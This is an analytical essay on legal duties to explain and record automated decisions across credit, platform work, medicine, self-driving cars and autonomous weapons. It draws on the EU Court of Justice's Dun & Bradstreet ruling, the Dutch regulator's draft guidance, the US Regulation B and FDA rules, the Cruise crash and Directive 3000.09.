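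Researchers could directly test whether explanations help people challenge decisions. They could plant errors in some case files, such as another person's missed payment, give half of the participants an explanation, and compare how many people with a wrong decision in each group find the error and appeal successfully. This would be harder with real cases, and there is little research to draw on so far. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the individuals whose cases went through them.

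## What the law requires when a decision changes a person's life

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. She asked how the check had reached its result, and the dispute went to the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice. Its judgment of 27 February 2025, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), sets out in detail what European law requires of an explanation.

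As an explanation, the agency sent the woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score suggested very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found that she could not afford €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The agency gave her no further information, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had complied, so CK went back to court.

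The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase entitled people to an explanation of an individual decision or only to a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice held that it gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

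The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). A complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used (paragraph 61). For a credit profile like CK's, a national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62), which is a counterfactual explanation.

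### True, and short enough to read

"Actually applied" in effect requires explanations to be faithful, though the judges don't use that word. If a bank's model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, the bank does not comply by sending her a convincing paragraph about her debts. In CK's case, the Court said the agency would have to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one that lost her the contract. The judgment sets no test for faithfulness, and the tests that researchers use can give conflicting results. Still, it is hard to see how a company could be confident of meeting the duty if it had never checked its explanation method against its own model.

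Because the explanation must be brief, a lender can't send the applicant its computation log. An attribution graph with 400 nodes would presumably be too long as well, even if every link were correct. A short explanation leaves out nearly all of the computation, so the lender must choose what to omit without making the rest misleading.

That choice needs care when the explanation is a counterfactual. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved her if she had owed €5,000 less. This could be true even if the model sets a stricter debt limit for people in her postcode, because the statement describes one result of the procedure rather than the procedure itself. The bank must also make clear which data the system used, so it would have to disclose that it used her postcode, and she could then ask why. A company that sends only a counterfactual is therefore taking a risk, despite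 paragraph 62.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check what the agency told her, CK would need the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require all of that. If a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

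In practice, a lender needs a brief explanation for the applicant and a much fuller record for a judge. The ruling does not order lenders to store every run of a network, but a lender that kept no records would struggle to prove which procedure it had "actually applied".

### Who made the decision

The phone company turned CK away, but Dun & Bradstreet had calculated the score. An agency in this position could say that it only supplies a number, while its customer says it doesn't know how the number is calculated. The Court had already closed this loophole in *SCHUFA Holding*, a December 2023 ruling about a German credit agency. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The judges didn't set a percentage for how much the score must count. A bank that refuses nearly everyone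 below 600 surely draws strongly on it, but a loan officer who treats it as one item in a long interview probably doesn't.

The GDPR restricts only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so an employee who approves every automated recommendation raises a similar problem. Human involvement is central to the Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber, which it fined €824,990,000 in August 2026 for its treatment of drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, says the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and when it temporarily or permanently blocked drivers with low customer ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) puts the fine at 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966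 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger.

Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. According to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, it also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that the events date from 2018 to 2022, that Uber has stopped the violations, and that it has appealed. No court has yet issued a final judgment.

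Newsbeast says the suspected frauds included needless detours to raise the fare. A driver who had gone around a closed road could easily have explained the detour, but only if Uber had told him which trip looked suspicious and someone had listened. A reasoning trail for such a decision should therefore also record which employee reviewed it, what she saw and whether she had the authority to overrule the machine. If Uber had such records for the permanent deactivations, they would presumably be its best evidence on appeal.

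The same Dutch authority has found similar problems in debt collection. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) describes the authority's investigation of 29 agencies, some of which used AI and information from social media to estimate whether people would pay. Some decisions were fully automated, and the authority warned that unlawful automation may already be widespread in the industry. It wants agencies to put a person in charge of decisions with serious consequences and to explain clearly how they use algorithms. The trade association said it could not yet judge whether the sample was typical of its members.

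The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objects to online hiring tests that show employers more detailed results than candidates, because candidates can hardly dispute an assessment they can't see. For people who work through apps, the EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR. It gives them a right to an explanation of decisions that an automated system supports, as well as those it makes alone. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

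Governments use automated systems to choose which cases officials will examine. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) addresses whether such tools need further legislation when used for tax returns and benefit claims. A family whose claim is selected may wait months for money while an official investigates, even though the claim has not been refused. One could argue, by analogy with *SCHUFA Holding*, that the selection is already a decision if its consequences are this serious or if the official nearly always follows it.

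### The Dutch draft

The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 gives specific instructions for applying the GDPR's broad phrases. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an organisation should offer everyone a general explanation, usually before it makes a decision. This covers the kinds of data it may use and how much each factor generally counts. A person who asks about her own case should get a specific explanation, which includes her data, the weight of each factor in the decision about her, intermediate results such as scores or risk categories, and how these led to the outcome.

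The authority recommends presenting the specific explanation in layers, starting with a brief overview that the applicant can click through for more detail. This seems a sensible way to be both brief and complete, provided the overview isn't misleading by itself. Organisations should also avoid internal jargon. The draft's example of what not to write is "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1", and its preferred alternative is a plain statement that the amount of the loan was the most important factor in the refusal. PPC Land reports that organisations normally have one month to answer a request.

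The authority's doubts about opaque models matter most for deep networks. Its draft arranges models on a scale that starts with short lists of rules, small decision trees and simple formulas. One example predicts a house price in euros as 100,000 plus 5,000 for every square metre, so anyone can see what another square metre adds. The scale ends with models that have many inputs, where an input may raise the result in one case and lower it in another. The authority thinks that no technique yet explains these models well enough for automated decisions, and it tells organisations to determine whether they can meet their duty to explain before they deploy one. The draft does not automatically put neural networks in this group, because additional techniques can sometimes make them partly transparent.

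This appears stricter than the Court's judgment. Paragraph 62 leaves room for counterfactuals, which a bank can produce even for a highly opaque model. A bank could reasonably rely on that paragraph, since the judgment binds national courts and a regulator's guidance does not. But the Court was describing what a judge could accept in a case like CK's, and it did not approve counterfactuals for every system.

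The authority also rejects a language model's account of itself as an explanation under the GDPR. In an example from the draft, reported by PPC Land, a model gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but doesn't describe how the model produced it. The draft also claims that such a model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. That may be too sweeping, because researchers are training models to report some of their internal values. The authority's conclusion is still sound for now, because a model's stated reasons can leave out whatever determined its answer.

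The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority's inquiry into right to explanation in automated decision making* (2026) then listed the authority as processing the responses. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, the programme entry for a workshop the authority held that month, says the guidance will be published "later this year". The law behind the guidance could also change. PPC Land reports that the EU is considering amendments to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, and that the Dutch government has warned that some of them would weaken core principles of data protection.

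### Does Article 86 already apply?

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

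Unlike the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if a human makes the final choice. A loan officer who refuses an applicant after reading an AI's recommendation would have to explain what part the recommendation played. But the article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also does not expressly require an account of the model's internal logic, so an explanation such as "The system rated your income as too unstable, and our loan officer agreed" might be enough.

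The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives a start date of 2 August 2026, which was correct at publication. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems on this list to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's draft of the delay covers the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk and sets duties for the companies that make and use them. Article 86 is in a different part, so on paper its original date stands.

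In practice, however, the right seems to wait until December 2027, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the provision that classifies a lender's scoring model as high-risk has been postponed. An applicant could argue that she has the right now because Article 86 refers directly to the list of high-risk uses, but a lender would have a good reply. Until a court decides, she would do better to rely on the GDPR. From 20 November 2026, a new EU credit directive will also give consumer borrowers a right to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment.

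### Principal reasons in the United States

United States law required reasons for credit refusals long before deep learning. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give the applicant specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or meet its internal standards. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This faithfulness requirement is much like the European one and has no exception for complex models.

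However, the explanation can be very short. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can just write "length of employment", which would tell the applicant which record to check but not how long she needed to stay in her job.

The commentary also accepts different ways of choosing the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points with those of people who barely passed, or with those of all applicants. Suppose she received 20 points for her debts and 30 for her time in her job:

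| Factor | Her points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 45 | 50 |
| Time in job | 30 | 50 | 65 |

Compared with people who barely passed, she is 25 points short on debts and 20 short on time in her job, so her debts come first. Compared with all applicants, she is 30 points short on debts and 35 short on time in her job, so her time in her job comes first. If a letter had room for only one reason, two lenders with identical models could lawfully send her different reasons. Each reason would be true only relative to the lender's comparison group, which the letter need not mention.

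No general federal law gives people a similar right for every automated decision about jobs or benefits, but the Constitution protects some people who already receive government support. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must tell welfare recipients the reasons and give them a hearing before stopping their payments.

Some states are adding broader duties. Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI law, takes effect in January 2027. In general, it requires companies to tell people what part an automated system played in an adverse decision, and to give them a way to correct wrong data and seek human review.

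California's privacy rules on automated decisions also apply from January 2027. They cover significant decisions that a business makes without real human involvement, in areas such as lending, housing, education, work and health care. On request, the business must explain the system's logic well enough for the person to understand how it processed her information to produce its output. But California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law, so many bank loans may fall outside these rules, and a job applicant may benefit more from them than someone refused a loan.

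### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known American case about an unexplained score is that of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin after the police linked him to a drive-by shooting. The report for his sentencing hearing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool that Rudin compared with a list of three rules. He was scored as high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company kept secret how it calculated them.

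In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. He could check the answers and public records that went into his COMPAS scores, and the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not determine the outcome. Reports that include COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.

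These limits probably don't protect defendants very well. Warning a judge that nobody has disclosed how the tool weighs its factors doesn't help her estimate how wrong the score might be. If she says she would have passed the same sentence without the score, nobody can rerun her decision to check. The European judgment handles secrecy better, because a company that refuses to tell the affected person how its system works must at least show a court or regulator.

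Nobody in *Loomis* showed that COMPAS was a deep network, though the case is often cited as a warning about AI. The method was secret because the company considered it a trade secret, and a company can keep a five-line formula secret just as easily.

### Britain's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since relaxed its restriction on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still request meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the judgment in CK's case when interpreting that phrase but don't have to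 follow it.

### A refusal letter put to the test

Suppose an online lender in the EU sends this letter:

> A computer refused your application for a €10,000 loan. No employee took part. The computer used your monthly income (€2,500), your debts (€15,000), your time in your current job (eight months) and your missed payments in the past two years (one). You scored 540 and needed 600. Your debts counted against you most, followed by your short time in your job. If you had owed €9,000 and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan. You can correct these facts, give us your view, ask an employee to review the decision, or challenge it.

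The table compares it with the main duties, including the American ones, as if the lender also operated there.

| Rule | What the applicant should learn | Does the letter comply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | what the system actually did with her data, in brief | probably, if every statement is true |
| Dutch draft | her data, the weight of each factor, intermediate results and their link to the outcome | partly, because it ranks the factors without giving weights |
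| Article 86, in effect from December 2027 | the system's role and the main elements of the decision | yes |
| Regulation B | specific principal reasons from factors actually scored | yes for the reasons, but it lacks the required notice about discrimination |
| California | how the system processed her information to produce the output | probably, if the rules cover her data |

She can check her income and debts herself. She can't tell whether the rest is true, but the lender can. It should load the version of the model that refused her, change her debts to €9,000 and confirm that the score reaches 600. It should also record the method and comparison group behind the statement that her debts counted most.

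The list of data needs checking too. Suppose an auditor finds that the model also received her postcode, and that changing it to a neighbouring district raises her score from 540 to 610. Every sentence about her debts could still be true, but the letter would break the European rule because she could not understand which of her data the system had used. It would probably break the American rule as well, since under the commentary a lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

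## What must be recorded and explained when lives are at stake

In medicine, transport and war, the law mostly demands tests before use, a record of events, and a person who can question or stop the machine. It mostly doesn't demand fuller explanations than it does in banking, even though a lender can usually correct a wrongful refusal and nobody can undo a fatal overdose, a crash or a missile strike.

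### Software that a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps to diagnose or treat patients can count as one. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in its version of 29 January, explains how the agency reads that exemption. The guidance itself binds nobody, but the law's four criteria do. To be exempt, software must:

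- not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and sensors
- work from ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a blood pressure reading
- support a professional's decision with recommendations
- enable her to "independently review the basis" for them, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software

A network that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how well anyone can explain its decisions.

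The two-input hospital alarm uses one laboratory result and one blood pressure reading, and its formula fits on a single line. Even a model this easy to read can fail the exemption's test of reviewability if a nurse has only a few minutes to act. The FDA's guidance lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device, which is not exempt, because it gives a specific diagnosis and a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. The FDA adds that people rely more on automated advice when a decision is urgent.

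A deep network could meet the FDA's criteria if the decision is not urgent and the software does not analyze images. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, how they built and tested it, whose data they used, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also warn the doctor if any of the patient's data are missing or look wrong. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its workings are a trade secret.

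One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's written findings. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

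The developer could answer every objection in the example without making the network more readable, by providing a list of inputs, a description of the data and a few of the highest-scoring variables for each patient. The FDA says it helps a doctor to see how the software's logic applied to her patient, but it doesn't ask for the internal steps. At an online meeting in March 2026, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a large language model may also pass if it lets the professional review the basis for its advice.

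The guidance's weak point is that it sets no test of faithfulness, meaning whether the variables on the screen are the ones that influenced the network. A developer could display SHAP scores or a model-generated explanation, and the doctor could not check either. Some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but the same official said the agency had no specific recommendations for what such tests should show. In the Michigan trial, a biased model reduced doctors' accuracy even when they were shown heat maps, which is a reason to doubt that displaying an explanation amounts to independent review.

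Software that fails the criteria can still be sold, but its developer generally has to meet the rules for devices, which for riskier products include showing the FDA evidence of safety and effectiveness before sale. The exemption therefore reduces regulation for software that a doctor can check. Alex London, who would judge medical AI by its results, has little reason to object to requiring such evidence for software she can't check.

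An American hospital that learns a device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death must notify the FDA and, if known, the manufacturer within ten working days. The report describes the event, but the reporting rule does not require the hospital to save a network's internal values.

How much that matters depends on who is asking. Suppose the alarm sounded at 02:10, a nurse arrived at 02:50 and the patient died. An investigator would want the model's version, its two inputs and the score, to find out whether the alarm should have sounded earlier. A court hearing a negligence claim would ask whether the staff acted as reasonable professionals would have, so it would care more about what the nurse could see and when. The family would probably ask why nobody came for 40 minutes. The alarm's log can show the delay, but the reason for it may be that one nurse was covering two wards.

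### What doctors must tell patients

The law on consent concerns treatment more than the reasoning behind a diagnosis. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks in the recommended treatment and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. American states differ, but many apply a similar test based on what a reasonable patient would want to know.

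The doctor caring for the woman with suspected preeclampsia at thirty weeks would have to discuss with her the risks of treatment, early delivery and waiting. If a language model had suggested the diagnosis, the doctor wouldn't have to explain which features were active inside it, just as she wouldn't have to describe her conversation with a colleague who had suggested it. The legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen concluded in 2020 that existing American consent law generally didn't require doctors even to disclose that they had used AI.

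Some states have since passed disclosure laws. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires clinics to label messages about a patient's health written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. A patient who learns that AI was involved can ask for a second opinion, but these laws don't entitle her to know why the AI favoured one diagnosis. There is a fair case for telling her more when a weakness in the model is itself a material risk. If developers had never tested the model on pregnant women, a pregnant patient would surely want to know that, and it would be more useful to her than a list of input scores.

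### What a car has to remember

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves data from the few seconds around a crash. UN Regulation 160 sets the standard in countries that apply it, including EU members. American rules don't require carmakers to install a recorder, but they specify what it must store if there is one. Self-driving cars also need to record whether the person or the machine was driving, because a court will ask that first.

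| Rule | What the vehicle must store |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160; US rule known as Part 563 | speed, accelerator and brake use for about five seconds before a crash, then crash forces, seat belts and airbags |
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane-keeping | when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, began an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision; the software version |
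| California Vehicle Code, for autonomous vehicles | sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |

A US amendment of December 2024 lengthens the recording from five seconds to 20, with ten readings a second, but set its first compliance date for September 2027.

None of these rules requires a car to store which objects its software recognised or what the networks computed. Nor do they require written reasons, such as those NVIDIA's driving models produce. The lane-keeping record shows that at 14:03:22 the system asked the driver to take over, and that he did so four seconds later. That could settle who was responsible for steering, but it can't show why the system missed a stationary lorry.

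The ordinary recorder may not even notice a pedestrian. It typically saves data when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag fires. Suppose a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a person of 70 kg at 30 km/h, and she is carried along with it. The collision slows the car by

$$\Delta v = 30 \times \frac{70}{1800 + 70} \approx 1.1 \text{ km/h}$$

which is far below the threshold. Braking wouldn't make up the difference, since losing 8 km/h in 150 milliseconds takes about one and a half times the force of gravity, more than ordinary tyres can manage. UN-standard recorders also respond if a device such as a pop-up bonnet activates to protect the pedestrian, but not every car has one.

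California's rule is the most useful to someone investigating a network. With the sensor data and the exact version of the software, engineers could run those 30 seconds again, inspect the network's internal values and change the scene to see what would have made the car brake. This works only if the company kept that version and the rerun reproduces what happened on the road.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

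On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

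Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash, largely from the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The software usually responded to minor side impacts by moving out of traffic, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. A camera on the left showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

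This is much more than the recorders in the table would have provided. An event data recorder, if it had triggered at all, could have shown that the car stopped and moved again. A recorder built to the lane-keeping rule could have added that the system had detected a collision. Neither would have shown that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, which engineers needed to know for the repair. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision.

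The reconstruction also comes close to showing whether the network missed the pedestrian or discounted her. Just after the impact, the car lost track of her, but a record of labels shows only that "person" was missing. To find out why the network didn't recognise a pair of legs beside a wheel, engineers would have to examine the training images or rerun the scene with changes. The training images might not have included anyone lying so close to the car, or something in this image might have caused the error.

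Two other questions could not be answered from the data. The first was whether pulling over was a sensible rule for a car that might have misunderstood what it had hit. Exponent judged that an alert human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. That is a judgement about the design, and it rests partly on evidence of what engineers discussed and tested before the crash. The second was what Cruise did with the information. Employees knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the woman, yet the company's first report to the federal road safety regulator left this out. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000.

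The central facts of the injured woman's case were in the log from the first day, but she and the regulators needed a rule requiring the company to hand them over and someone outside it who could check them.

### What the Pentagon means by traceable

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons, and its latest confirmed text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A person need not approve every shot, and might instead exercise judgment earlier by choosing the area, the time and the kinds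 of target.

The directive requires realistic testing and controls that trained operators can readily understand. It also calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It incorporates the department's principle that AI should be "traceable", which means that staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data and documentation. Traceability in this sense is a history of how people built the system. A September 2026 Pentagon rule on AI-assisted programming uses the word similarly, requiring teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. An investigator would need such a history, but it wouldn't show why a weapon selected one truck over another.

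According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum emphasizes control and performance. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, says it aims for military AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and protected from interference. Just Security would use the update to tighten the directive's definitions, since people routinely confuse autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. A commander needs to know her weapon's category to tell how much judgment a rule leaves to her.

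In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended that states ban those that target people, and limit the rest by place, duration and type of target, with a human able to intervene and switch them off. These recommendations are not existing law.

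"Explain" here applies to a weapon's effects, so a military could meet much of this standard without tracing the network's circuits. A commander can predict fairly well what a weapon will hit if it attacks only objects with a certain radar signature, within one square kilometre of sea, for ten minutes. A network that identifies "hostile vehicles" in a town is much harder to predict, and a fluent explanation after each strike wouldn't help people whose vehicle it had misidentified.

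### Who answers for an unexplained strike

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that an autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully and leave nobody who could fairly be blamed. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombing soldiers who had surrendered. Its designers might have warned that it could choose wrongly. The commander who sent it neither chose that target nor gave orders that determined it. Nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

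A faithful reasoning trail would fill this gap in some cases. Suppose the trail showed that the network had mistaken a white flag for a weapon, and engineers had seen the same error in tests but said nothing. The engineers would then bear serious responsibility for the deaths. But if nobody could have foreseen the error, even a perfect trail would reveal only what caused the deaths, not anyone to blame for them.

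The usual reply is that whoever deployed the weapon is responsible, whether or not its decisions can be explained. Governments meeting at the UN in 2019 endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that US policy requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising NSPM-11, adds that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for their obligations under it. On this view, a commander who can't tell what a weapon will attack has a good reason not to launch it. In many legal systems, the owner of a tiger likewise pays for the harm it does, even if nobody can explain why it attacked.

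That comparison works well for compensation but less well for punishment, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Suppose tests in open desert found that a weapon mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one once in every 1,000 attacks, and nobody had tested it in towns. One commander uses it in the desert, as instructed, another uses it in a town, and each strike kills a family. The test report and the second commander's order are enough to show a court that she took an unjustified risk, even without the network's internal steps. The first commander may have done nothing wrong, in which case the victims' relatives would know the cause of the deaths and might receive compensation, but would have nobody to blame.

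Human decisions can also cause deaths for which nobody is convicted. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Investigators could question the crew and their commanders, and found that the crew had mistaken the hospital for another building. The military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it concluded that nobody had attacked a hospital on purpose. The charity had a detailed account of the errors, but it came from the military that had made them, and the charity called for an independent inquiry.

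Sparrow's argument is therefore too strong if it means that autonomous weapons always leave nobody answerable. It is most persuasive when errors become routine. A weapon that is wrong once in 1,000 attacks will make about 20 mistakes in 20,000, and each can look like an accident that is nobody's fault, even though somebody decided that 20 was acceptable. The most important record shows who made that decision, on what evidence, and whether the error rate stayed the same in combat. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, and recent evidence gives that criticism some support.

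In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements didn't align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance rather than rules. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February. If nobody monitors a weapon in use, its error rate in combat stays unknown, and a commander can truthfully say she couldn't have known it.
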